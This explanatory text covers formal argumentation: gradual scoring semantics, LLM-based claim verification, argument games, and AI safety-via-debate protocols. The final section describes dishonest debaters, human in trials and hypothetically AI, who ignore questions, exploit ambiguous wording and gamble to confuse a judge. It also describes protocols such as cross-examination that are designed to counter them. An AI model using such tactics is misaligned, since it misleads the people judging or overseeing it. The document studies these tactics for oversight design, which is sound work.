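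Amgoud and colleagues suggest that the right policy depends on the subject. If a Fields medallist asserts something and three students deny it, we would probably believe the medallist. In an argument over who is the best YouTuber, the number of followers matters more. For AI debate, quality seems the better guide in mathematics, where one valid counterexample is enough to refute a claim and failed ones don't count, however many there are. Compensation is more plausible for questions that depend on accumulating evidence, provided the objections are independent.

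Some gradual rules also differ from Dung's in that an attack can weaken an argument but not destroy it. Under the principle of resilience, an argument with a positive base score always keeps some strength. Amgoud and colleagues motivate this principle with disputes over capital punishment and abortion, where no formal rule lets one argument eliminate another, but they treat it as optional. The categoriser satisfies resilience, but DF-QuAD does not, because an attacker with strength 1 reduces an unsupported argument to 0.

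Whether a defended argument regains its full strength depends on the method. In the grounded labelling, Bali and the expedited service that defends it are both labelled "in". The categoriser always ranks an unattacked argument above an attacked one, so Bali never returns to 1. In DF-QuAD, Bali's recovery depends on how strong its defender is. Suppose Bali has a base score of 0.7 and the passport objection has 0.9. If the expedited service is certain, with a base score of 1, the objection falls to 0 and Bali returns to 0.7. If the expedited service has a base score of 0.8, the objection keeps a strength of 0.18 and Bali recovers only to 0.57. This seems to me the clearest gain over labels, which cannot express that a reply partly worked.

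Partial recovery also weakens Horty's objection to reinstatement but doesn't answer it. With base scores of 0.5, the argument that the new Microsoft employee is a millionaire still rises from 0.25 to 0.375 when the claim about department X is added.

### Why scores may never settle

If a graph has no cycles, one pass starting from the unattacked arguments determines every score. Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018) proved in *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* that this works for a broad class of rules. In a cycle, each score depends indirectly on itself, so the usual procedure is to start from the base scores, recalculate every argument at once, and repeat until the scores stop changing.

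Repeatedly updating the strengths of arguments may never produce stable values. For example, two arguments might attack each other under DF-QuAD, both with a base score of 1. Both start at strength 1, so each reduces the other to 0. At 0, neither weakens the other, so both return to 1. The strengths alternate forever, although any pair adding up to 1, such as 0.5 each, would satisfy the equations. With base scores of 0.5, the same two arguments settle at one third each.

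*Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (Potyka, 2018) gives an example in which strengths fail to converge even with less extreme base scores. Two arguments have base scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and each attacks itself and supports the other. After one DF-QuAD update their strengths are 0.18 and 0.82, after another they are 0.96 and 0.04, and each keeps alternating between high and low. Potyka also proved that DF-QuAD converges if each argument has at most one attacker or supporter in total and all base scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, which covers the mutual attack at 0.5.

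One remedy is to weaken the effect of attackers and supporters until the scores stop swinging, but then arguments can no longer move far from their base scores. Under one such cautious rule, an argument that starts at 0.9 can never fall below 0.81, whatever the evidence against it. Potyka prefers to keep the original rule and take smaller steps, moving each score only part of the way towards its new value. In his example, the scores still failed to settle with steps of 80%, but with steps of 50% they settled at about 0.64 and 0.36. He had no proof that small steps always work, but he knew of no case where they failed.

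The categoriser avoids the problem because its equations have exactly one solution on every graph. *Analytical Solutions for the Inverse Problem within Gradual Semantics* (2022) credits Pu with the proof. However, the categoriser gives 0.62 both to two arguments that attack each other and to all three arguments in a cycle of three, so it doesn't distinguish these cases as preferred semantics does. Neither issue arises in debates where every move responds only to earlier moves, because the graph has no cycles.

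### Verdicts calculated from a model's arguments

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses DF-QuAD to decide whether claims are true. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against. In the larger version, it also writes one argument for and one against each of those, for seven arguments in total, counting the claim. The model then rates how convincing each argument is, and those ratings become the base scores. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's strength, and the system answers "true" if that strength is above 0.5.

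The researchers either fixed the claim's base score at a neutral 0.5, so that only the other arguments could affect the verdict, or asked the model how confident it was in the claim. They compared both methods with three simpler ones, which were asking the model for a true-or-false answer, asking it for a confidence figure, and asking it to reason step by step before answering.

The tests used 500 claims from each of three sources: common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medical examination questions. Half the claims were true, so guessing would score 50%. The table averages the published accuracies over the seven language models tested on all three.

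| Method | Misconceptions | Multi-step questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 72.4% | 66.4% | 60.4% |
| Confidence figure | 72.4% | 65.4% | 59.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.3% | 67.7% | 62.3% |
| One argument each way, claim starts at 0.5 | 66.6% | 59.6% | 55.1% |
| Seven-argument version, claim starts at 0.5 | 67.4% | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| One argument each way, model scores the claim | 73.6% | 66.1% | 58.1% |
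| Seven-argument version, model scores the claim | 72.9% | 65.3% | 58.0% |

Using arguments alone was less accurate than asking the model directly. Adding the model's confidence in the claim restored accuracy to roughly what that confidence gave on its own. These were small or inexpensive models that newer ones have long since surpassed, but the stronger GPT-4o showed the same pattern on the medical questions. It scored 85% when answering directly, 74% with one argument for and one against from a neutral start, and 83% when it also scored the claim.

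Freedman and colleagues put more weight on another advantage, that a person can see how the system reached its verdict and correct it. In one case the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a base score of 0.9. A user who spots the fallacy in that argument can lower its score to 0.5, and the verdict changes to "true". The researchers proved that under DF-QuAD, lowering the base score of an argument against the claim, or raising the score of one on its side, cannot weaken the claim.

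A correction of this kind fixes only one case. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system designed so that corrections carry over to later cases. ArgEval reads clinical guidelines, builds one general graph of arguments for each treatment, and attaches a condition to each argument. For example, one objection to surgery applies only if the tumour involves critical brain structures or the patient is very frail. For a new patient, the system removes the arguments whose conditions do not hold and runs DF-QuAD on the rest.

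The test of ArgEval used 360 invented patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and nine treatments. Each of the 3,240 pairs of patient and treatment was labelled recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, according to rules that an oncologist helped to write. The table shows how often each method's score matched the correct label with each of two language models.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
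|---|---|---|
| Model scores each treatment directly | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| New arguments for every patient, best of four versions | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| ArgEval, best of eight versions | 84.9% | 88.2% |
| ArgEval, worst of eight versions | 44.3% | 62.8% |

The measure is lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe", and 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended", so a score of exactly 0.5 seems to match all three. Dejl and colleagues therefore also measured how well each method ranked the treatments, and the best versions of ArgEval did well on that too. ArgEval also took little compute, with its best version generating about a quarter as much text as the same model did when scoring treatments directly.

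To test whether corrections carry over to other patients, the researchers took a version of ArgEval with middling performance and examined its mistakes on a single patient. They slightly adjusted the base scores for one radiotherapy treatment and clarified two descriptions that the system used to decide whether surgery was unsafe. The match rate over all the patients rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, level with direct scoring by the same model. The gain reflects both changes, so the effect of the base scores alone is unknown.

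### Does the calculation only repeat the model's opinion?

In both systems, the same language model writes the arguments, assigns their base scores and determines which arguments support or attack which others. A sceptic could say that DF-QuAD only does arithmetic on the model's own judgements.

Research on the "inverse problem" gives this objection some mathematical support. In *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics*, Oren, Yun and colleagues (2022) start from a graph and a desired ranking of its arguments, and look for base scores that produce the ranking. *Abstract Weighted Based Gradual Semantics in Argumentation Theory* (2024) solves the problem for a family of rules. For example, one version of the categoriser divides each argument's base score by 1 plus the sum of its attackers' strengths. To find the base scores for a desired order, one can choose any target strengths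 in that order and multiply each target by 1 plus the sum of its attackers' targets. The resulting base scores stay below 1 if the targets are small enough. Whoever sets the base scores can therefore put the arguments in any order without changing which arguments attack which.

DF-QuAD can reverse the holiday verdict in the same way. With base scores of 0.1 for the expedited service, 0.9 for the passport objection, 0.7 for Bali and 0.5 for Alaska, Bali ends at 0.13 and Alaska at 0.43. This result is right if the expedited service is very doubtful, but DF-QuAD would produce the same result if the model had wrongly scored the service that low.

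The objection is especially strong for argumentative language models because their graphs are symmetrical, so every argument that has an attacker also has a supporter. If all the base scores were 0.5, attack and support would cancel everywhere and every claim would end at 0.5. Unless the model declines to write one of the arguments, which its instructions allow, only the scores can separate a true claim from a false one. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei et al., 2025) did set every base score to 0.5 when testing whether models could reproduce such calculations, but it used human debates whose graphs were not symmetrical.

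The arguments may still add something to the model's initial confidence in a claim. While choosing their prompts, Freedman and colleagues tested the two separately and together on a smaller set of claims. With the prompts they selected, the arguments alone were right 61.3% of the time, the model's confidence alone 65.0%, and the two combined 67.5%. But they selected those prompts because the combination did best, which biases the comparison in its favor, and in the main tests its advantage over confidence alone almost disappeared.

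ArgEval tests more directly how much one base score matters. Four of its eight versions started each treatment at 0.5, and the other four let the model choose the starting score. Letting the model choose lowered the match rate in all eight comparisons across the two language models, in one case from 84.9% to 52.4%. Dejl and colleagues suggest that the model gave high scores to treatments that are good in general but unsuitable for particular patients. Having a model score the conclusion can therefore improve results or make them much worse, depending on what information it has when it answers.

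Mistaken links can do more harm than mistaken scores. In the earlier Bali example, raising the passport objection's score from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower Bali's score from 0.42 to 0.38, while recording the beaches as an attack instead of a support would lower it to 0.15. Argumentative language models fix each link before the argument is written. They ask a model for an attack or a support and assume that the model writes what was requested. In Freedman and colleagues' introductory example, the claim is that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The attacking argument opens by citing a lack of precise historical records, which is a reason to be unsure but hardly evidence that no ban took place. The model still scored the argument 0.70.

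The graph at least shows that score, so a person can challenge it. DF-QuAD guarantees that lowering the score will not weaken the claim, but the person has to know enough about the subject to see that 0.70 is too high.

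## When does winning an argument game prove the argument acceptable?

The labelling procedure and the gradual rules both start from the whole graph. An argument game tests a single argument. A proponent defends it, an opponent attacks it, and the rules determine which replies are legal and who wins. The game may end without the players reaching most of the graph.

A winning strategy is a plan of replies that wins whatever the opponent does. If the proponent has one, the argument is acceptable under a given semantics, provided the game is *sound* for that semantics. A game is sound if every argument for which the proponent has a winning strategy is acceptable, and *complete* if the proponent has a winning strategy for every acceptable argument. Winning a single play is weaker evidence, because the opponent may have overlooked the best attack.

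*Uncertainty in Abstract Argument Games* (Grossi and van der Hoek, 2012) gives a courtroom example. A witness says she saw the defendant leave the scene shortly after a murder. The opponent could object that she is short-sighted, but the proponent can answer that she was wearing glasses. The opponent could also object that the scene was dark and she was too far away, and the proponent has no answer to that. An opponent who chooses the eyesight objection loses, even though the grounded labelling marks her testimony "out" (rejected).

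### The Standard Grounded Game

The Standard Grounded Game tests whether an argument belongs to the grounded extension. Caminada and Dunne believe it was the first game to do so. It has four rules:

1. The proponent opens with the argument in dispute.
2. The players then alternate, and each plays one argument that attacks the argument just played.
3. The proponent may not play the same argument twice, but the opponent may.
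4. A player who has no legal move loses.

In the holiday dispute, the proponent plays the argument for Bali, the opponent plays the passport objection, and the proponent replies with the expedited service. Nothing attacks the expedited service, so the proponent wins. The opponent never had a choice of moves, so this one play is a complete winning strategy. But if the graph also contains the objection that every hotel in Bali is full, the opponent can play that instead and win immediately.

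The ban on repetition matters when attacks form a loop. Suppose the proponent argues that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the opponent answers that he was not a pacifist, because he was a Republican. The only reply is the Quaker argument, which the proponent has already used, so the proponent loses. This matches grounded semantics, which leaves both arguments undecided. Grossi and van der Hoek use a version without the ban, so a play can go on forever, which they compare to two people repeating "yes it is!" and "no it isn't!". The proponent loses any endless play, so the proponent has to break the deadlock in both versions.

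We can draw a winning strategy as a tree with the disputed argument at the root. Each of the proponent's arguments has all its attackers as children, because the strategy must include a reply to any of them. Each of the opponent's arguments has exactly one child, which is the proponent's reply. Every branch ends with an unattacked argument from the proponent.

In a finite graph every play ends, because the proponent eventually runs out of new arguments. A theorem that Ernst Zermelo published in 1913 then implies that one of the players has a winning strategy. If the proponent has none, the opponent can always win by playing well.

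### Why the game is sound and complete

In a finite framework, the proponent of an argument has a winning strategy in the Standard Grounded Game exactly when the argument is in the grounded extension. The proof uses the characteristic function F, which takes a set of arguments and returns every argument that the set defends. Applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, gives F¹ = F(∅), F² = F(F(∅)), and so on. Each of these sets contains the one before it, and the largest is the grounded extension.

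**Soundness.** Take a winning strategy for an argument A, and let *k* be the largest number of proponent moves on any branch of its tree. We show by induction on *k* that A belongs to Fᵏ.

- If *k* = 1, the tree consists of A alone. The opponent has no reply, so A has no attackers and belongs to F¹.
- Suppose the claim holds for *k*, and take a tree with at most *k* + 1 proponent moves on a branch. For every attacker B of A, the strategy contains a reply C that attacks B. The part of the tree from C downwards is a winning strategy for C, with at most *k* proponent moves on a branch, so C belongs to Fᵏ. Hence Fᵏ attacks every attacker of A. It therefore defends A, and A belongs to Fᵏ⁺¹.

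To prove completeness, suppose A is in the grounded extension and first appears in Fᵏ. We show by induction on *k* that the proponent has a winning strategy for A.

- If *k* = 1, nothing attacks A, and the proponent wins by playing it.
- If *k* is larger, Fᵏ⁻¹ defends A. Whatever attacker B the opponent plays, some C in Fᵏ⁻¹ attacks B. The proponent plays C and carries on with the winning strategy for C, which exists because C first appeared in an earlier set than A did.

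Under this plan, the proponent never breaks the ban on repetition, because each argument the proponent plays comes from an earlier set than the proponent's previous one. The plan also limits how long a play can last. Defending an argument that first appears in Fᵏ takes at most *k* moves by the proponent and *k* − 1 by the opponent, a total that equals the argument's min-max number.

Grossi and van der Hoek prove both directions for their version of the game by a similar induction. Caminada and Dunne instead show that the proponent's arguments in any winning strategy form a strongly admissible set, which may be only part of the grounded extension. The players can therefore establish one argument without working out the rest of the grounded extension.

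### A game for preferred semantics

An argument in the grounded extension is labelled *in* by every complete labelling. Credulous acceptance under preferred semantics requires only one labelling that accepts the argument. In *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, Caminada distinguishes arguments that *have to be* accepted from those that *can be* accepted. To show that an argument can be accepted, the proponent only needs a position that survives questioning, while the opponent tries to lead the proponent into a contradiction. Caminada compares this to Socratic discussion and cross-examination in court.

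The preferred game changes who may repeat an argument:

- The proponent must attack the opponent's latest argument, and may reuse earlier arguments to do so.
- The opponent may attack anything the proponent has played so far, but may not repeat an argument.
- If both players use the same argument, the opponent wins, because the proponent has had to both accept and reject it.
- Otherwise, a player who cannot move loses.

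In the Nixon dispute, the proponent now answers the Republican argument by playing the Quaker argument again. The opponent can't repeat the Republican argument and has nothing else to play, so the proponent wins. The proponent could also win by starting from the Republican argument. This matches the two preferred extensions, each of which contains one of the two arguments.

The opponent needs to be able to return to earlier moves. Suppose a and b attack each other and both attack c. The proponent plays c, the opponent plays a, and the proponent answers with b. If the opponent could attack only b, the proponent would win, because only a attacks b and the opponent has already used a. The proponent would win even though no admissible set contains c. The rules instead let the opponent return to c and attack it with b. Both players have then used b, so the opponent wins.

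In this game, unlike the Standard Grounded Game, winning one play is enough to prove the argument acceptable. The proponent wins only when the opponent has run out of questions, having raised every attacker of every argument the proponent played. A careless opponent can therefore delay a strong objection but not leave it out. Since the proponent has answered every attacker and no argument has appeared on both sides, the proponent's arguments form an admissible set. Some preferred extension contains that set.

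Losing one play proves much less, because the proponent may have chosen a bad reply when a good one was available. Finding good replies can be hard, as we would expect given that credulous acceptance is NP-complete. A winning play can still be short. The proponent can win in 2*m* + 1 moves by defending a position that rejects *m* arguments, provided that no acceptable position containing the disputed argument rejects only some of those *m*.

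The game can be adapted to stable semantics, under which every argument must be in or out, by adding one kind of move. The opponent may ask about any argument not yet mentioned, and the proponent must accept either that argument or one of its attackers. Caminada compares this to an interviewer who switches from banking to abortion to see whether a politician has a consistent view on everything.

Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics is harder to test in a single dialogue. In Shams and Oren's (2016) *A two-phase dialogue game for skeptical preferred semantics*, one player tries to build an extension that omits the disputed argument, and the players then check whether that extension is preferred. The basic game gives the correct answer only if both players play perfectly, so Shams and Oren add another game around it to handle mistakes.

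### Making the opponent concede

The Grounded Discussion Game combines a test for the grounded extension with the advantage that one won play is proof. It has four moves, each about a single argument:

- **Has to be:** the proponent claims that the argument is in under every complete labelling.
- **Can be:** the opponent claims that an attacker of the proponent's argument is in or undecided under at least one complete labelling.
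- **Concede:** the opponent accepts that an argument has to be the case, having retracted all its attackers.
- **Retract:** the opponent gives up an argument, having conceded one of its attackers.

The opponent must concede or retract whenever the rules allow it. Otherwise the opponent challenges the most recent claim not yet conceded, and the proponent must answer with an argument that attacks the challenging argument. The game ends and the proponent loses if either player repeats an argument that either of them has already put forward, whether as something that has to be the case or as something that can be the case. The proponent wins when the opponent concedes the original argument.

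Here is a game about Bali, using the original four-argument holiday graph.

| Move | Kind of move | Argument | Why the move is legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has to be | Bali | The proponent opens |
| 2 | Can be | Passport objection | It attacks Bali |
| 3 | Has to be | Expedited service | It attacks the passport objection |
| 4 | Concede | Expedited service | Nothing attacks it |
| 5 | Retract | Passport objection | The opponent has conceded its attacker |
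| 6 | Concede | Bali | The opponent has retracted its only attacker |

If the graph also contains the hotel objection, an opponent who starts with the passport still wins. After move 5 the opponent can't concede Bali, because the hotel objection also attacks it and the opponent has not retracted that objection. The opponent must raise it next, and the proponent has no reply. In the Standard Grounded Game, the opponent would have lost the play by opening with the same attack.

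At every point in the game, the grounded labelling marks the conceded arguments "in" and the retracted arguments "out". Conceding the original argument therefore proves that it is in the grounded extension. The game is also complete, because the proponent can be sure of winning with any argument in the grounded extension by always choosing the attacker that appears earliest in the sequence F¹, F², and so on.

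A game can be incomplete even if a single win proves the argument acceptable. Caminada describes an earlier game, which he designed with Mikołaj Podlaszewski, in which a single win also proved that an argument was grounded. But the proponent sometimes needed the opponent's cooperation to win, so some grounded arguments had no winning strategy. A computer using that game to defend a correct answer could lose to an uncooperative user.

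### Why one proof can be exponentially longer

In the Grounded Discussion Game, a proponent who follows this plan makes one claim for each argument that the opponent concedes. The opponent makes one challenge for each argument they later retract. The number of moves is therefore twice the number of arguments labelled during the game. The game about Bali takes six moves to label three arguments.

A winning strategy in the Standard Grounded Game can be much larger, because the same argument may appear on many branches of the tree. Both Caminada and Dunne and Caminada use an example with eight arguments:

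- B₁ and C₁ attack A.
- B₂ attacks B₁, and C₂ attacks C₁.
- B₃ and C₃ each attack both B₂ and C₂.
- D attacks B₃ and C₃.

The proponent can answer B₁ only with B₂, and C₁ only with C₂. After either reply, the opponent can continue with B₃ or C₃, and the proponent answers both with D. The tree has four branches and 13 nodes. The Grounded Discussion Game is slightly longer here, at 16 moves.

The comparison changes as the graph grows, because extending the pattern by four arguments doubles the number of branches but adds only eight moves to the Grounded Discussion Game. With 40 arguments, the tree has 1,024 branches and 4,093 nodes, while the Grounded Discussion Game needs 80 moves. The game is shorter because concessions and retractions hold until it ends. Once the opponent has retracted B₃ and C₃ while discussing B₂, neither can come up again in the discussion of C₂.

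A single play of the Standard Grounded Game is still short, at 21 moves in the 40-argument graph. A computer can store the whole strategy as a list with one reply for each of the 20 arguments the opponent might raise. The work becomes exponential when someone has to check every branch of the tree to be convinced.

This matters for Caminada's intended use, explaining a computer's conclusions to people. In his example, a system recommends a medicine, a doctor objects that the patient is diabetic and might suffer side effects, and the system replies that recent studies found the side effects minor. Caminada hoped such discussions would increase users' confidence in correct answers, but had not yet tested this.

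### The game in which a player who cannot move loses

The proponent either wins or loses the Standard Grounded Game, so the result doesn't distinguish an argument that is out from one that is undecided. The win-move game, which is older and simpler, makes this distinction. Two players take turns moving a token along the arrows of a graph. A player who can't move loses, and a play that never ends is a draw.

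To use the game for arguments, we reverse the arrows so that each move goes from an argument to one of its attackers. From Bali, the first player can move only to the passport objection. The second player then moves to the expedited service, and the first player has no move.

The value of a position is the result for the player about to move if both players play as well as possible. It corresponds exactly to the grounded label:

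| Value for the player about to move | Available moves | Label of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | None, or only moves to won positions | In |
| Won | At least one move to a lost position | Out |
| Drawn | No move to a lost position, but at least one to a drawn position | Undecided |

A lost position stands for an accepted argument because the player about to move has to attack the argument, and loses if every attack fails. In *The Skeptic's Argumentation Game*, Bowers, Xia and Ludäscher call this player the Skeptic, who tries to show that the argument is defeated, and the other player the Optimist, who tries to show that it stands.

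Ludäscher and Xia (2023), in *Games and Argumentation*, call the rules for the two problems "identical twins". Written as logic programs, they are:

- defeated(X) ← attacks(Y, X), not defeated(Y)
- win(X) ← move(X, Y), not win(Y)

An argument is defeated if some undefeated argument attacks it, and a position is won if some move leads to a position that is not won. Written as programs, these two rules differ only in their names and the direction of the arrows. The standard way of solving the game also matches the grounded procedure. It marks positions without moves as lost, then repeatedly marks a position as won if some move leads to a lost position, or as lost if every move leads to a won position, until nothing changes. The unmarked positions are drawn. In the Nixon dispute, both positions stay unmarked because the players can move back and forth forever.

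The correspondence also allows a precise definition of mistakes. *Winning by Numbers*, by Bowers, Caminada and Ludäscher, defines a blunder as a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss. With the hotel objection in the graph, the first player can win from Bali by moving to that objection, so moving to the passport objection instead is a blunder. The second player would then win the play, but Bali is still a won position for the first player and is still out, because its value depends on the strategies available, which a bad move does not change.

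### When the players are unsure which attacks count

So far, both players have known the whole graph. In a real dispute, they may not know which attacks a judge will accept. Grossi and van der Hoek represent this uncertainty as a set of possible graphs, each with a probability, and assume that both players assign the same probabilities. The probability that an argument is grounded is the total probability of the graphs whose grounded extensions contain it.

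In one example, two politicians debate whether to cut taxes or improve public services. They think 70% of the public see no conflict between the two aims, while 30% regard better services as a decisive reason against cutting taxes. The argument for tax cuts is therefore grounded with probability 0.7.

If the players learn the judge's view before they begin, the game still matches the semantics. For example, the interviewer might be drawn from a group with the same 70–30 split, but both politicians know that interviewer's opinions before they start. They then play the ordinary game on that interviewer's graph, so the proponent of tax cuts can guarantee a 70% chance of winning, which is exactly the probability that the argument is grounded. Grossi and van der Hoek prove that the match holds in general.

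The match can fail if the players have to argue without knowing the judge's view. Consider the murder witness again, with three possible judges.

| Probability | What the judge accepts | Witness's testimony |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | The darkness objection, but not the eyesight objection | out |
| 50% | The eyesight objection and the reply about glasses, but not the darkness objection | in |
| 40% | The eyesight objection, but neither the reply about glasses nor the darkness objection | out |

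The testimony is grounded with probability 50%, but the opponent can make only one objection. Raising the darkness wins only with the first judge, a 10% chance. Raising her eyesight, to which the proponent replies with the glasses, wins only with the third judge, a 40% chance. The opponent therefore does best to raise her eyesight, and the proponent wins 60% of the time. This is 10 percentage points higher than the probability that the testimony is grounded, because the first judge would have accepted the darkness objection but never hears it.

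Grossi and van der Hoek attribute the failure to the uncertainty combined with the limit of one argument per move. They conjecture that letting players make several arguments at once would restore the match. This would work in this example because an opponent who raised both objections would win with the first and third judges, giving each side a 50% chance of winning.

### When the players have private knowledge

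Players may also know things their opponents don't. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial in which the prosecutor has found a suspect's identity card near the scene of a murder. The suspect says somebody stole the card. When the prosecutor adds that nobody else was near the scene, the suspect claims to have been at a facility at the time. But nobody can enter that facility without an identity card, so the alibi undermines the claim that the card was stolen. The prosecutor could not have made this objection before the suspect mentioned the facility.

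In the formal game, two players build arguments from facts and rules. Both know the facts, but each also has private rules. On each turn, a player must reveal some private rules that, together with the rules already public, establish that player's conclusion. The revealed rules become public, so the other player can use them too. A player who has no such rules to reveal loses.

Revealing more can help or hurt, as two small examples show. In both, the facts are a, d and f, and the proponent wants to establish b.

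- **Revealing less is better.** The proponent can derive b directly from a, or derive c from d and then b from c. The opponent has rules that lead from c and f to "not b", but has no way of establishing c. The direct argument wins, while the longer one gives the opponent the missing step.
- **Revealing more is better.** The proponent can derive b from a, and "not c" from d. The opponent can derive c from f, and then "not b" from c and d. The direct argument for b is not enough by itself. The proponent also has to reveal the rule for "not c", which blocks the opponent's argument.

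If both players know all the rules, the game needs only one move. Each player can work out whether the whole set of rules establishes the conclusion, and in this logic that takes time proportional to the set's size. If the players have private rules, deciding whether any selection of a player's private rules succeeds on the current turn is NP-complete. Checking one selection is easy, but *n* private rules allow 2ⁿ selections. Governatori and colleagues prove NP-completeness by translating a known NP-complete problem into this one. In the known problem, an agent must choose which intentions to give up to meet its obligations.

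The result covers only the choice of a move that puts a player ahead for now. It doesn't account for what the opponent might reveal next, so a player who solves the problem perfectly may still regret the move. It is also a worst-case result, and many actual disputes may be much easier.

Private knowledge also changes what a sound game can establish. In *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2014), two agents begin without a shared graph and build one by stating rules, assumptions and grounds for rejecting those assumptions. Fan and Toni prove that a claim that succeeds under their rules is acceptable in the framework formed from everything the agents disclosed. They prove versions of this result for admissible sets and for the grounded extension. However, an agent may withhold relevant information or make up rules.

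In the holiday dispute, suppose Bob knows about the expedited passport service but never mentions it. The disclosed graph contains only Alaska, Bali and the passport objection, and Alaska belongs to its grounded extension. Alice can win the game for Alaska without either player breaking a rule, although Alaska would be out if Bob had told the judge about the service.

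## How do debate protocols reach a verdict?

The rules of a formal argument game determine which replies are legal and who has won. In an AI debate, a judge has to decide whether a reply is good, so the protocol must specify what the judge evaluates, what happens to unanswered points, and what each debater gains or loses.

### One line of argument, one winner

In Irving and colleagues' original zero-sum game, the judge reads the whole debate and then names one winner, without scoring individual statements or adding up each side's good points.

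The debate follows a single line of argument, and a debater who switches to a different one concedes, so Alice loses if she drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule would be unnatural in a human discussion, where people learn from each other and change their minds. But they have in mind debaters already trained to be strong, which should open with their best answer.

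A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's arguments. If Bob gives three reasons for choosing Bali and Alice shows that one of them is misleading, Alice should win even if she ignores the other two. In competitive debating between people, however, speakers lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered. The one-refutation rule keeps AI debates short because the debaters can go straight to the most contentious point. But if Alice refutes Bob's weaker point, the judge may still believe his more emotional one, so Irving and colleagues suggest stating the rule explicitly in the instructions.

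The rule works poorly when a case rests on many pieces of weak evidence, since an opponent can always find fault with one of them. In such cases, the protocol can require debaters to state their confidence in each point. The opponent can then attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated that confidence.

The judge can't return a verdict of "undecided", but a debater can win by arguing that nobody can answer the question with confidence. Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. The judge should reward an admission of ignorance only if the debater defends it successfully, because otherwise debaters could use it to avoid any question.

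When only winning counts, a debater who is behind has a reason to gamble, for example by confusing the judge. One remedy in the paper lets the judge give one debater any score *a* between −1 and 1, and the other −*a*. Debaters then have a reason to avoid gambles that lower their expected score, even those that raise their chance of an outright win.

### Narrowing the dispute to one claim

In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe free-form debates that a team at OpenAI tried with human debaters in 2019. The team settled on short but confusing physics problems, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a worse one. The dishonest debater often ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to change the subject. Judges struggled to track which objections had been answered.

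The team responded with a recursive protocol, which breaks an argument into smaller claims and moves the whole dispute to one of them. The protocol runs in stages, each starting with one debater defending a claim and the other defending an objection to it.

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. Each consists of two to four smaller claims and has a limit of 250 characters.
2. Both then object to whatever they like in the other's argument, including the step from the smaller claims to the conclusion.
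3. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. If a challenged objection remains and the limit on the number of stages allows, one such objection and the claim it targets become the subject of the next stage. Whoever wins that stage wins the whole debate.
5. Otherwise the judge decides whether the current claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it.

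The rules don't specify who chooses the objection in step 4. In their trials, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose, which made the test harder.

In their worked example, the debaters argue about how many primes there are up to 20. The dishonest debater says nine, and the honest debater says eight. There are four primes between 10 and 20, so a total of nine requires five primes up to 10. The honest debater challenges that claim, because there are only four, and it becomes the subject of the second stage. The dishonest debater then claims that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". The third stage covers only this range, which the judge can check by looking at a few numbers.

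The dishonest debater could have exploited the ambiguity of the word "between". If the range includes 5, it contains two primes, 5 and 7. But 5 is also one of the three primes up to 5, so adding three and two counts it twice. If the range excludes 5, the addition is valid but the range contains only one prime. A debater who never had to choose a meaning could use the first to defend the count and the second to defend the addition.

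Cross-examination prevents this evasion. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from the moment it made a particular statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument was attacked later, so it can't tailor its answer. The questioner can ask the question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer helps most. In the example, the copy says that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10, so the honest debater attacks the count. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition, and if its answers had varied, he could have shown the judge the contradiction.

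In the physics debates, the ambiguity was harder to spot. In one problem, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so water spills over the edge. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water spills only if the displacement of the ice and air together increases, and it doesn't. This was hard to explain in a few words, but asking the debater in advance which displacement they meant would show the opponent where to attack.

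A saved copy of an AI system can answer such questions. People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues propose that human debaters work in teams of two. The second member sees the debate only up to the disputed statement and says what it meant. Barnes and colleagues had not yet tested this version.

The judge assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, so any claim both accept counts as true, and a debater caught lying loses. The assumption may be false, but honesty is still the best strategy if the judge favours an honest debater over any dishonest one, however the judge would decide between two liars. The assumption can cause problems in training, which starts with imperfect debaters, because a judge who rewards only complete honesty may give them no reason to become slightly more honest.

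The treatment of concessions is also unreliable. If the debate ends because the debaters have conceded every objection, the judge is told to assume that each one would probably have succeeded. But when a debater challenges an objection, the whole debate then depends on it. Suppose an honest debater would have a 90% chance of winning after conceding an objection, but only an 80% chance of defeating it by challenging it. The debater should concede, even though the objection is probably bad. Barnes and colleagues recognised that the instruction was wrong but had not found a better one.

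Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), report several later changes:

- **Comparing answers:** The judge decides which of two answers to a question is better, because asking whether a single claim is "true" caused its own disputes.
- **Misleading arguments:** Each argument comes with the extra question of which answer its claims favour overall. A debater can contest that when every individual claim is true but the whole is misleading.
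- **Endless repetition:** A debater must give up a little of its score to choose where the debate goes next, which discourages returning to the same question.
- **Probabilities:** A scoring rule replaces winning and losing when debaters disagree about how likely something is.

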